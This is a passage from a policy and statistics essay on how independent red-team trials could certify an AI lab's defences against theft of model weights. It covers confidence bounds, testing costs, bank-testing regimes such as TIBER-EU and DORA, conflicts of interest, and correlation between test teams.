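With each of these substitutes, the testers start from an assumed breach, so the exercise measures only the chance of theft after entry. Someone still has to estimate the chance of entry and multiply the two to get the overall chance of theft.

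Suppose a lab claims that an OC3 operation has at most a 10 percent chance of success, and the control team has simulated three routes. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Chance of entry (estimated) | Chance of theft after entry (measured) | Chance of theft | Chance of theft if entry is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribed researcher | 30% | 15% | 4.5% | 15% |
| Compromised supplier | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
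| Device planted in an office | 40% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| At least one succeeds, if independent | | | 11.1% | 27.3% |

The verdict on the bribed researcher depends on the chance of entry, which no tester measured. The route is well within the limit if that chance is 30 percent, but exceeds it if entry is certain. RAND gives bribery a score of 4, which means 60 to 80 percent. The chance of theft would then be between 9 and 12 percent, a range that falls on both sides of the limit. RAND's score is also an estimate for an average company, and this lab may be much better defended.

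A report can show this dependence by giving the break-even value, which here is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67 percent. The bribery route stays within the limit as long as a gang would recruit such a researcher in fewer than two out of three operations, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. The planted device requires no such estimate, because 5 percent is below the limit even if entry is certain.

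It is therefore safer to assume that entry is certain, which is reasonable for methods that RAND scores 4 or 5 but too harsh for rare ones. For example, placing a candidate scores 1 for OC3. If a spy had a 20 percent chance of entry and then succeeded 15 percent of the time, this method would add only 3 percentage points to the overall chance of theft.

An attacker can also try several routes, and in the example the three together exceed the limit even though each is within it alone. If the routes aren't independent, the combined chance of success may be lower, for example because one server stops all three attacks. It can exceed the sum of the three, 11.5 percent, only if the attacks help each other. For example, a bribed researcher could switch off the alarm that would have caught the supplier's component. RAND notes that its scores for individual methods don't reflect an attacker's ability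 to combine them, so some trials should give testers two starting points at once.

Other tests can help estimate the chance of entry. Suppose a gang can approach the 20 people who are allowed to copy the weights, and each has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to help. If nobody reports the approach, the gang has a 64 percent chance of recruiting at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if 30 percent of those approached report it, and the first report ends the operation, the chance falls to about 14 percent (5 ÷ (5 + 30)).

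The lab can measure the reporting rate with fake approaches that never mention money. RAND's SL4 measures already include occasional tests of employees' integrity. However, an attacker who has hidden their identity well might avoid being caught after a report and try again under another name, in which case the 14 percent would be too low.

Financial regulators collect a different kind of evidence. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for red-team tests on live systems, bases the attacks on intelligence about the target. In its guidance, the ECB (2025) asks for this intelligence to cover employees' usernames and passwords, information for sale on the dark web and, where relevant, ways into the premises. If investigators found a researcher's working password for sale, the lab could hardly call it unrealistic to give testers that researcher's account.

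### A table of what the exercise covered

The report on an exercise should list all 38 methods and mark each as tested, simulated or untested. "Tested" should mean that the testers carried out the attack, and "simulated" that they received the access it would have provided and continued from there. Everything else is untested, including attacks that the rules allowed but nobody tried. A team that is free to choose its route will ignore many methods, so the control team may have to assign some of them. These are some possible entries for an SL3 exercise:

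| Method | Status | What the exercise covered | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Tested | Calls and messages to work accounts | The result counts directly |
| Direct access to machines | Tested in part | Offices, but not the cloud company's data centre | The claim excludes entry to the data centre |
| Bribery | Simulated | Two volunteers in research roles | The result depends on the estimated chance of recruitment |
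| Compromised services or equipment | Simulated | An update from one supplier | The result depends on the estimated chance of entry; other suppliers remain untested |
| Wiretaps | Untested | Nothing | The claim excludes them |
| Access that leaders approve | Untested | Nothing | The claim excludes it |

For an untested method, the lab can either narrow its claim or add an estimate of the risk. Suppose the tested and simulated routes add up to a 6 percent chance of theft, and the lab wants its claim to cover access that its leaders approve. RAND's score of 2 for OC3 means that this method has a 20 to 40 percent chance of bringing an attacker closer to an average company's weights. If a quarter of those cases ended in theft, the method would add 5 to 10 percentage points and push the total over the 10 percent limit. A lab that thinks this estimate is too high for its own leaders has no test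 result to support that view, so it will usually have to exclude the method and say so next to the level it claims.

These exclusions weaken a claim more at the higher levels. Of the four methods that no exercise should attempt, only approved access scores above 1 for OC3, so leaving out the other three only slightly weakens a claim about criminal gangs. For OC5, all four score above 1. An SL5 claim that excluded approved access and leverage over the lab, which both score 5, would leave out attacks that RAND expects to work more than 80 percent of the time against an average company.

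## How many trials are needed, and what do they prove?

A single trial proves little, even if it covers every route on such a list, because a weak lab can stop a strong team by luck. Repeating the trial makes luck a less likely explanation. The examples use standard statistical methods to work out how many repetitions are enough, but the labs in them are invented.

### What a run of failed attacks rules out

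If every trial has the same chance *p* of ending in a theft and trials don't affect each other, then each attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attacks in a row all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A lab that would lose its weights in half of all trials stops five teams in a row with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. So if all five teams fail, either the lab would lose its weights in fewer than half of trials or it was very lucky.

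The upper confidence bound makes this precise. It is the highest success probability that the trials haven't ruled out at a stated confidence. Call a trial clean if the attack failed. At 95 percent confidence, a series of clean trials rules out any value of *p* that would have given the lab less than a 5 percent chance of so clean a record. The bound is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

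With one clean trial at 95 percent confidence, 1 − *p* = 0.05, so *p*, the chance that a team steals the weights, can be as high as 95 percent. A lab that would lose its weights to nineteen teams in twenty still has a 5 percent chance of passing a single trial. Three clean trials lower the bound to 63 percent, and ten lower it to 26 percent.

| Success probability to rule out | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Cost at OC3 (95%) | Cost at OC4 (95%) |
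|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | $14 million | $140 million |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | $29 million | $290 million |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | $59 million | $590 million |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | $299 million | $3 billion |

For a long series of clean trials, the bound at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Sixty clean trials give a bound of about 5 percent, and halving the bound takes about twice as many trials.

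Trials that the control team halts don't count. If it halted two of 11 supposedly clean trials, the confidence that *p* is at most 20 percent falls from 91 to 87 percent. The problem is worse if the control team tends to halt attacks that are going well, because the remaining trials then make the lab look safer than it is.

### What repetition costs

The costs in the table use RAND's maximum budgets of $1 million per OC3 operation and $10 million per OC4 operation. If those budgets leave out wages, 29 OC3 trials would cost another $18 million to $60 million at the hourly rates of $60 and $200 used earlier. The OC4 series would cost more than the nearly $200 million that Google reportedly spent to train Gemini Ultra. At OC5, 29 trials would cost $29 billion.

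Time is as much of a problem as money. An OC3 trial lasts about six months, so running 29 in sequence would take more than fourteen years, and by then the lab would have changed too much for the first result to still apply. Running them all at once would require 290 skilled testers. It would also change the test, because 29 teams would set off so many alarms that the security staff would either be on constant alert or stop paying attention.

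Assumed-breach trials are much cheaper. Two testers who start with an employee's account and work for four weeks put in 320 hours, which costs $64,000 at the higher rate, so 29 trials cost less than $2 million. Fewer trials may also be enough. If attackers get such an account in half of their operations, as in the earlier example, a 10 percent limit on the overall chance of theft allows a 20 percent chance once they have the account. Showing this takes 14 clean trials instead of 29, but the saving depends on the estimate that attackers get an account half the time. Testing one defence at a time is cheaper still, but it leaves the problem of combining the results.

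### Passing a weak lab and failing a strong one

Any pass mark risks certifying a lab that doesn't meet the standard or failing one that does. The confidence level limits only the first risk. If passing requires that no team succeed, a lab that easily meets the standard can still fail because one team got lucky.

For example, a certifier might want to show with 90 percent confidence that attackers succeed at most 20 percent of the time. Eleven trials with no thefts would show this, as would 18 with at most one theft or 25 with at most two. The next table gives the chance that labs of different strength pass each test.

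| True chance of theft per trial | 11 trials, no thefts | 18 trials, at most one | 25 trials, at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 31% | 45% | 54% |
| 20% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

A lab at the 20 percent limit has about the same chance of passing each of the three tests, but a good lab's chance varies widely between them. A lab with a true rate of 5 percent, a quarter of the limit, fails the 11-trial test 43 percent of the time. The longer tests fail it less often because they allow for an occasional loss. At RAND's OC3 budget, moving from 11 to 18 trials costs $7 million and raises this lab's chance of passing from 57 to 77 percent.

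A lab with a true rate of 10 percent also meets the standard, but it has at best about an even chance of passing any one of the three tests. A lab therefore needs a true rate well below the limit to pass reliably, and a regulator who announces a limit of 20 percent is in practice asking for a rate nearer to 5 percent.

For the same reason, failing the test doesn't show that a lab's security is weak. If one team in 11 succeeds, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 36 percent, with 95 percent confidence at each end. This result should be reported as inconclusive, but the lab would still have to fix whatever the successful team exploited.

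### What a prior belief adds

Here, 95 percent confidence means that only about one in twenty labs exactly at the 10 percent limit would survive 29 trials. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the lab meets the standard. To calculate that chance, someone has to estimate how likely the lab was to meet the standard before the trials. This estimate is called a prior, and Bayesian statistics provides the rule for updating it with the results.

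In the simplest case, a lab is either strong, with a 5 percent chance of theft per trial, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. A strong lab survives three trials with probability 0.95³, or 86 percent, and a weak one with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent. If both types were equally likely before the trials, the chance that a lab with three clean trials is strong is 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.34), or about 71 percent.

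| Chance of a strong lab before testing | After 3 clean trials | After 11 | After 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 71% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sceptic and an optimist still disagree almost as much after three trials as they did before, but after 29 their priors hardly matter. Few labs will pay for 29 full trials, so the answer will usually depend heavily on the prior, and a report that gives a Bayesian result should state which prior it used.

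One common prior, meant to be neutral, treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It gives the same bounds as the formula above with one extra clean trial, so 28 clean trials are enough to get below 10 percent. But it isn't really neutral, because it implies an even chance that attackers would succeed more than half the time. That is far too pessimistic for a lab with an isolated network and probably too optimistic for one that keeps its weights on laptops.

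Audits and design reviews are a better basis for a prior, but they don't produce a complete one. A reviewer may be able to defend the statement "I am 80 percent sure that the chance of theft is at most 5 percent" but have no view on how the remaining 20 percent is distributed. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed for safety-critical software, uses only that statement. Of all the priors consistent with it, the reviewer uses the one that gives the lab the worst result.

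Suppose this reviewer wants to become 95 percent sure that the chance of theft is at most 10 percent. In the worst case, the 80 percent belongs to labs with a rate of exactly 5 percent, because among the good labs these are the least likely to have a clean record. The other 20 percent belongs to labs just over the 10 percent limit, which are the bad labs that trials have most trouble exposing. After *n* clean trials, the reviewer can be sure to this degree:

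0.8 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ)

This comes to 84 percent after five clean trials, 88 percent after 11 and 95 percent after 29. The reviewer's belief therefore saves no trials compared with the simple formula. A reviewer who started out 90 percent sure would need 14, so audit evidence strong enough to justify that starting confidence can replace half the trials.

The method is too pessimistic if taken literally, since nobody believes that every lab has one of exactly two success rates. Its advantage is that the result holds for everyone who accepts the one starting statement. That statement is still a judgement. It could be checked against a public record of labs that passed an audit and then faced a long series of attacks, but no such record exists.

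### Stopping early

In a sequential test, the certifier reviews the evidence after every trial and stops once it is strong enough to pass or fail the lab. This can take fewer trials than a test with a fixed number. For example, if eleven teams are scheduled and the first four all steal the weights, the other seven trials are unnecessary.

One version keeps a running score, starting at 1, of how much better the results fit a weak lab than a strong one. If a strong lab has a 5 percent chance of theft per trial and a weak one 20 percent, a theft is four times as likely at the weak lab, so it multiplies the score by 4. A trial without a theft is slightly less likely there, so it multiplies the score by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. To keep the chances of passing a weak lab and of failing a strong one to 10 percent each, the certifier passes the lab when the score falls to 1/9 and fails it when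 the score reaches 9.

The lab passes after 13 trials without a theft. With one theft it needs 22 trials to pass, and with two it needs 31. It fails if teams steal the weights twice in the first five trials or three times in the first 14. The strong lab passes about 93 percent of the time and the weak one about 10 percent. A fixed test needs 32 trials to match those rates. The sequential test takes about 20 on average for the strong lab and 16 for the weak one, so at OC3 it saves at least $12 million on average. But the trials have to run in sequence, or at least in small batches, which makes the calendar problem worse.

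The certifier must write down the stopping rule before the first trial. Otherwise, a lab could sign up for 11 trials, fail with one theft, and ask for seven more because one theft in 18 trials would also be acceptable. After a second theft it could ask to go on to 25 trials, and after a third, to 32. Each test on its own has at most a 10 percent chance of passing a lab at the 20 percent limit. If such a lab can move to the next test whenever it fails, its chance of passing rises to about 19 percent.

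Bayesian calculations are less sensitive to whether the certifier planned in advance when to stop testing. The same prior and the same complete list of results give the same updated belief either way. This doesn't help if the lab leaves out trials that went badly, and a lab that can keep testing until the results look good will still pass more often than one that can't. Registering every trial with an outside party before it begins would deal with both problems.

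### Effort in place of time

A team that fails after six months has surely provided more evidence than one that fails after a weekend, but so far we have counted each as one trial. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for a way to measure the difference. They borrowed the idea from reliability engineering, which measures how often a machine or program fails per hour of use. They objected that a higher security rating at the time reflected more safeguards in the design but didn't guarantee better resistance to attack.

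Hours of use are a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues instead used the attacker's effort, which combines money, time, experience and ability. Effort can include work done before the attack, such as practising on a different system. It also covers bribes, which take almost no time but are more likely to work if they are larger.

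They then defined a security function, R(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), where *E* is the effort needed for the next breach. R(*e*) is the probability that an attacker who has spent effort *e* still hasn't got in. A claim of protection against OC3 is one point on this curve. It says that the lab should still be secure, with a probability of, say, 90 percent, after an attacker has spent as much effort as an OC3 operation would.

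The simplest curve is exponential, R(*e*) = exp(−λ*e*), with a constant λ. Every additional hour of work has the same small chance of success, no matter how many hours have already failed. If this were true of AI labs, only the total effort would matter. An OC4 operation involves 208,000 hours of labour, 20 times as much as an OC3 operation, so one clean OC4 trial would provide as much evidence as 20 clean OC3 trials. The upper bound on an OC3 attacker's chance of success would be 14 percent after one clean OC4 trial, compared with 95 percent after one clean OC3 trial.

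That would be a huge saving, but Littlewood and colleagues doubted the assumption behind it. They pointed out that it makes many small attacks equivalent to a few large ones, and they gave reasons why the chance of success per unit of effort might change during an attack:

- It may fall, because attackers try their most promising ideas first.
- It may rise, because attackers learn from failure. Someone who guesses among 1,000 possible passwords has a 1 in 1,000 chance at first, but after 900 wrong guesses the chance is 1 in 100.
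- Breach may never become certain. Some systems might resist unlimited effort, in which case the curve levels off above zero.

The first two effects could roughly cancel out, leaving a nearly exponential curve. The paper proposed testing this by having "tame" attackers target a real system.

### Students attack a university network

Two of the paper's writers tried this with researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on 22 Unix workstations that shared one file server, run while other people were using them. The researchers planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year computer engineering students with a keen interest in the subject. Each had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The usual administrator played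 the owner, and an experimenter monitored both sides.

The researchers chose attackers of similar skill because they didn't know how to include expertise in a measure of effort. They decided against planting flaws in the system, which would have produced more breaches but less realistic ones. They mainly wanted to learn whether such experiments were feasible. They distinguished their experiments from the "tiger team" attacks that some organisations already commissioned, because tiger teams looked for weaknesses and did not try to collect data for predicting security. Most commercial red-team exercises today have the same purpose as tiger teams, so their results are hard to turn into probabilities.

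Later experiments gave clearer results. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), Jonsson and Olovsson invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. From this and similar experiments, they hypothesized that attacks go through three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and when they do it is mostly luck. They succeed much more often in the standard phase, then less often in the innovative phase.

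Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, report that the times between breaches in the standard phase were exponentially distributed. They concluded that traditional reliability methods might therefore apply to security. The thesis *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* is more cautious about its own two experiments and calls an exponential distribution "not improbable" for this phase. This means that a statistical test didn't reject the exponential distribution, but with limited data it might not have rejected several others either.

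There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to weight theft. Students who already had accounts on an ordinary university network could break in repeatedly, so the times between breaches could be measured. At a well-protected lab, the first theft is what matters, and a team might spend its whole trial in the learning phase or succeed only with an innovative attack, neither of which the exponential result covers.

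The same phases can make short trials a poor guide to longer attacks. If a team needs six weeks to understand a lab's systems, then 29 four-week trials might all be clean whether the lab is strong or weak. The formula would give a bound of 10 percent for four-week attacks, but that bound wouldn't apply to six-month ones. Giving testers the design documents is meant to shorten the learning phase, but the control team should check that it does, for example by recording when each team makes its first serious attempt.

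Even one of the experimenters didn't expect simple curves to work in general. In *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen argue that planning and strategic reasoning make an attack too complicated to model with a simple random time variable, and they call non-exponential failure rates the normal case in security. In one example, someone may have replaced a component with a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function. They model the component as a mixture of two types, a sound one and a tampered one that tends to fail early. The longer the component works properly, the more likely it is to be sound, so its failure rate appears to fall even though nobody has improved it.

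Some later research relied less on attack experiments. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) uses a component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill to calculate the expected time to break into it. This method needs no red team, but because it relies on known vulnerabilities, it is least useful against attackers whose main advantage is knowing vulnerabilities that others don't.

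The research on effort therefore supports recording how much work each team did, but not adding the hours together as if they were interchangeable. Until someone measures the curve for systems like an AI lab's, it is safer to count a full-length attempt as one trial.

A lab also can't count years without a known breach as trials its defences passed, because it doesn't know how much effort attackers spent and may have missed a breach. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using tests to compare what the owner notices with what an all-knowing observer would see. In a red-team exercise, the control team is close to being that observer. If a lab's staff noticed only four of ten staged intrusions, its claim that nobody has ever broken in deserves little weight.

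### Repairs between trials

All these calculations assume that every team attacks the same system, but repairs change it between trials. If the only theft in twenty trials comes in the tenth and leads to a major repair, the first ten trials test the old system and the last ten test the new one. The last ten alone give a bound of 26 percent.

Trials in which the testers fail to steal the weights also lead to repairs, because the testers usually still find flaws, as all ten professionals did in the university experiment by Lin and colleagues. The control team could avoid some of these repairs during the series by withholding the testers' findings until it ends, but it would have to disclose anything a real attacker could exploit in the meantime.

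One solution is for the lab to freeze the system, making no changes until the last trial has ended, so that all the results count together. This is statistically the cleanest option, but it leaves known flaws unfixed and security updates uninstalled for months. Freezing is more practical on an isolated copy of the relevant systems, though a copy lacks the real staff and suppliers.

A compromise is to repair the live system but keep the old flaw in the copy. If a later team reaches the repaired spot, the control team lets it try the flaw in the copy, and counts the trial as a theft if the team succeeds and can finish the attack from that point. The results then describe the original system, while the real weights are better protected. This works for a software bug but hardly for a careless administrator, because carelessness can't be recreated on request.

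Alternatively, the lab can repair the flaw and restart the count. The new series describes the repaired system, which is the one people care about. But a lab with unlimited restarts will pass eventually, even if its repairs achieve nothing. If its true rate stays at 20 percent, it will need 53 trials on average to get 11 clean ones in a row. At the same rate, a lab that may restart only twice has a 24 percent chance of passing. To bring this back below 10 percent, the certifier would have to require 16 clean trials in each series instead of 11.

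Restarting also discards information, since a lab that has fixed three serious flaws is probably safer than it was. Reliability-growth models try to use that information. Engineers record how long a program runs between failures, fix the cause of each one, and use the lengthening gaps to predict when the next failure will come. In security, the equivalent measure would be the effort attackers spend between breaches.

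Littlewood and colleagues cite several classic models of this kind. In Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, a program starts with a fixed number of faults that contribute equally to its failure rate. Every repair works and creates no new faults, so each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model treats the improvement as uncertain, so a repair can also make the program less reliable.

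The assumption that all flaws are equally likely to be exploited matters a great deal. Two labs could each have four flaws and start with a 34 percent chance of theft per trial. At the first lab, a red team has a 10 percent chance of finding and exploiting each flaw. At the second, the chance is 30 percent for one flaw and 2 percent for each of the other three, and the lab repairs the 30 percent flaw first.

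| Repairs made | Chance of theft, four equal flaws | Chance of theft, one large flaw and three small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| One | 27% | 6% |
| Two | 19% | 4% |
| Three | 10% | 2% |

After the first repair, one lab is still worse than the 20 percent limit and the other is well within it, but a certifier who has seen only one theft can't tell them apart. Growth models need a fair number of failures to show which pattern applies, and a lab close to meeting its standard has very few. For this reason, Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security. They also noted that attempts to evaluate extremely reliable software had been "notably unsuccessful".

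The models also assume that the conditions of use stay the same, but attackers' conditions change. A team that starts a year later has better tools and may have heard how the previous teams got in, so a lab could improve steadily while the time between thefts stays the same.

Growth models are more useful for deciding when to begin the certification trials. A lab with a 20 percent chance of theft passes the 18-trial test one time in ten, so it would probably waste $18 million. If it first ran a few practice trials and fixed the weaknesses they exposed until the chance of theft had fallen to 5 percent, its chance of passing would rise to 77 percent. The practice results wouldn't count towards the certificate, and the lab would freeze the system before the first certification trial.

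## How can the teams be kept independent of the lab and of each other?

Repeated trials are useful only if every team tries its best to win and the teams don't all overlook the same flaws. A team that the lab picks and pays may hold back to avoid embarrassing its client. Even teams with no ties to the lab may use the same methods and tools, and then twenty failed attacks can be little more informative than one.

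### How financial regulators supervise attacks on banks

Financial regulators have detailed rules about who may attack a bank in a test and who oversees the work. Under the British scheme, CBEST, regulators can request a test as part of supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one (Bank of England, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*). Four parties take part: the regulator, a control group inside the firm, a threat-intelligence provider that studies who might attack the firm and how, and a penetration-testing provider that carries out the attacks. The firm first agrees the scope and hires the providers. The intelligence work and the attacks follow, and the test closes with repairs and a review by supervisors. In 2024 a related scheme, STAR-FS, extended this kind of testing to more firms (Bank of England, 2025).

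TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's scheme, has nearly the same roles. National authorities can choose whether to adopt it, but an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has made such tests compulsory for financial institutions that authorities select for their importance and risk. DORA requires these institutions to run a test on live systems at least every three years, although an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests.

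The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules. For a bank, a test goes through these steps:

1. The authority notifies the bank, which has three months to submit a project plan and a code name. The bank then forms a control team. Apart from top management, nobody else at the bank should know about the test.
2. Within six months of the notification, the bank lists its critical functions, states which ones the test will cover and explains any omissions. The bank's management and the authority both have to approve this scope.
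3. The control team chooses the threat-intelligence provider and the testers. It can't hire them if the authority considers them unqualified.
4. The threat-intelligence provider, always an outside company, typically spends about four weeks on its research and proposes attack scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three. At most one of them can rest on a speculative future threat.
5. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report every week to the control team and to the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access, known as a leg-up.
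6. The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the last attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders write their own report and replay the attack with the testers. The bank later submits a summary and a repair plan.
7. The authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules.

Under the bank rules, the team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of such tests and at least two other testers with two years each. Three people working full-time for 12 weeks put in about 1,440 hours, or 14 percent of the labour assumed earlier for an OC3 operation, so a lab exercise that met only these rules would be too small for SL3.

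### Who controls the test

The bank makes many of the decisions, but the authority can block most of them. No equivalent authority oversees weight security at AI labs, so a regulator or an independent certifier would have to take on that role. The last column lists ways a certifier could go further than the EU rules.

| Decision | EU rules for banks | Possible rule for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the testers | The bank chooses, and the authority can refuse | The certifier draws teams by lot from an approved list |
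| Paying them | The bank hires and pays them | The lab pays the certifier in advance, and the certifier pays the teams |
| Setting the scope | The bank proposes, and the authority approves | The certifier sets it, starting from every place that holds the weights |
| Ending the attacks | Bank, testers, intelligence provider and authority agree | The rules fix the end date before the first trial |
| Reporting the findings | The testers report to the bank, which passes the report on | The testers send the report to the lab and the certifier at the same time |

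The choice of testers can decide the result. Suppose that half of the qualified firms would steal a lab's weights in 5 percent of trials and the other half in 30 percent. If the certifier draws a firm at random for each trial, the lab has a 12 percent chance of getting through 11 trials without a theft. If the lab can pick only the weaker firms, which are still qualified, its chance rises to 57 percent.

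The lab should still be able to object to a team, for example because one of the testers used to work for a competitor. But it should have to give the certifier a reason, and the certifier should record every objection, because a lab could in effect choose its testers by rejecting team after team.

A fixed fee doesn't reward a team for going easy on the lab, but it doesn't reward effort either. A bonus for stealing the dummy weights would give the testers a reason to keep trying in the last month of the exercise. Someone other than the testers would then have to decide whether they succeeded and whether they kept to the rules.

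A team may also go easy on a lab because it hopes for more work. The EU rules prohibit threat-intelligence staff from simultaneously helping to defend the bank or providing other services that could create a conflict of interest, but they don't address the prospect of later contracts. A certifier could exclude any firm that has sold services to the lab in the past two years and require the others to agree not to sell to it for two years after the exercise. In a small market, this would exclude some of the best teams. Irregular, for example, already sells red-teaming to labs.

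A bank's control over the report is a smaller problem than the table suggests. The authority's test managers get weekly updates during the attacks, and under TIBER-EU they can contact the testers directly, so a bank would struggle to hide a successful attack. A lab should be able to correct factual errors and remove secrets from any version that others will read. If the certifier keeps the testers' original report and the lab's comments, it can check that the lab removed only secrets.

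DORA also allows some institutions to use their own employees as testers, if the authority approves. These institutions must hire external testers for at least one test in three, and the largest banks must always do so. With a test every three years, an institution could go nine years between external tests. The ECB strongly encourages external testers, because employees already know what the bank's alarms can detect and have grown used to its systems. At a lab, that knowledge would make employees useful for practice trials or for playing an insider. Their failed attacks shouldn't count towards a certificate, though, because the prospect of explaining a successful attack to their own managers might discourage them from trying hard.

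The attestation at the end of a bank's TIBER-EU test doesn't depend on the result. It gives the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack phase and whether the bank used its own testers, but it doesn't have to say whether the testers reached their targets. The ECB says the tests don't produce a "pass or fail", because their purpose is to help the bank learn. A test manager can withhold the attestation, for example if someone cheated or the defenders were tipped off, but not because the testers reached their targets.

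This removes much of a bank's reason to choose weak testers. A lab would have far more to gain from an easy test if its certificate depended on the result, so copying the bank rules unchanged would probably not be enough.

### When one company supplies both sides

Security exercises at American nuclear plants involved a more direct conflict of interest. In 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for the exercises run by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Wackenhut also employed the guards at about half of the plants. Critics objected that the company would be testing its own work and had a commercial reason to let its guards win. The NRC replied that its own staff designed and judged the exercises. A 2005 law then required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the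 results.

The critics could point to a recent case at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that Wackenhut guards there had seen the plans for mock attacks before an exercise in summer 2003. The site's manager had become suspicious because the guards did better than expected. The inspector general considered the results tainted and unreliable.

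Y-12 belonged to a different programme, so the scandal doesn't show that anyone went easy on the guards at power plants. But if one company supplies both the attackers and the guards, an outsider can't easily tell a strong defence from a half-hearted attack. The NRC controls the design of the exercises, but that only partly solves the problem, because the attackers still decide how hard to fight. A lab's certifier would face the same problem if the testers' parent company also ran the lab's security monitoring, so the certifier should check who owns each firm as well as who its clients are.

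### How thirty trials can be worth four

Even if every team is honest, their results may be correlated. Survey researchers have a similar problem. People from the same household tend to give similar answers, so researchers learn less about a country by interviewing ten people from one household than ten from different households.

The correlation between two trials, *r*, is 0 if the outcome of one doesn't help to predict the other. It is 1 if both always end the same way. If every pair among *n* trials has the same correlation, the approximate number of independent trials they are worth is:

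effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 30 trials with a correlation of 0.2, this is 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 4.4.

| Trials | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of trials can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, so at a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand trials would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

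If 30 independent teams all fail, the upper confidence bound on the chance of theft is just under 10 percent. With 4.4 effective trials, it is about 49 percent. The second figure is rough because the bound also depends on how the teams' results are linked. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all 30 teams think so alike that they share one result, and an 80 percent chance that they are fully independent. The correlation is again 0.2, but the bound is 75 percent because the 30 trials may amount to only one.

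The bank tests weren't designed to produce this kind of evidence. A TIBER-EU test typically uses one red team for all its scenarios. If the outcomes of three scenarios had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent trials.

### Making the teams less alike

Using several firms is the simplest way to reduce the correlation. The next table assumes 30 trials, split evenly among the firms, with a correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same firm. The last column adds a correlation of 0.05 between trials by different firms, because many testers took the same courses, use the same tools or once worked together.

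| Firms | Trials per firm | Effective trials if firms are independent | Effective trials if firms are slightly alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 21.4 | 10.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 12.2 |

If the firms are slightly alike, going from one firm to three adds 3.5 effective trials, while going from 10 to 30 adds only 1.3. After the first few firms, finding testers with different backgrounds is therefore more useful than adding more firms. One team might be strongest in cloud systems, another in hardware and a third in deceiving staff. Each team still needs enough general skill to finish an attack, because a hardware specialist who is stopped at the login page won't provide much evidence about how secure the hardware is.

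Teams can also start from different places, such as a researcher's account, a supplier's update or the public internet. This makes them less likely to get stuck at the same point, but the combined result then applies only to the average of the starting points. If ten trials start from each of three places and all 30 are clean and independent, the bound is about 10 percent for the average but 26 percent for any one place, because only ten trials tested it. An attacker who can choose would pick the weakest of the three, so the report needs to give the separate bounds too.

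Teams shouldn't share findings, even indirectly, until the series ends. If the control team gives the second team a hint because it helped the first, both will probably try the same route. To prevent this, a different member of the control team could handle each team, following written rules about when to give help.

The threat-intelligence report can also make teams more alike. In a bank's test, the report helps testers imitate likely attackers, but if 30 teams read the same report, they may all start with the attack it describes as most likely. A certifier could commission reports from two providers and let a few teams work without one.

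Teams that are kept apart can't pool their knowledge the way a state can combine many specialists in one operation. Each team must therefore be strong enough by itself to match its attacker class, since using many weak teams can't make up for a lack of strong ones.

### Estimating the correlation

Nobody has published a value of *r* for attacks on AI labs. A certifier could try to measure it on a reference network that about half of all teams can break. Two teams from the same firm would both succeed or both fail about 50 percent of the time if their results were independent, and 60 percent of the time if the correlation were 0.2.

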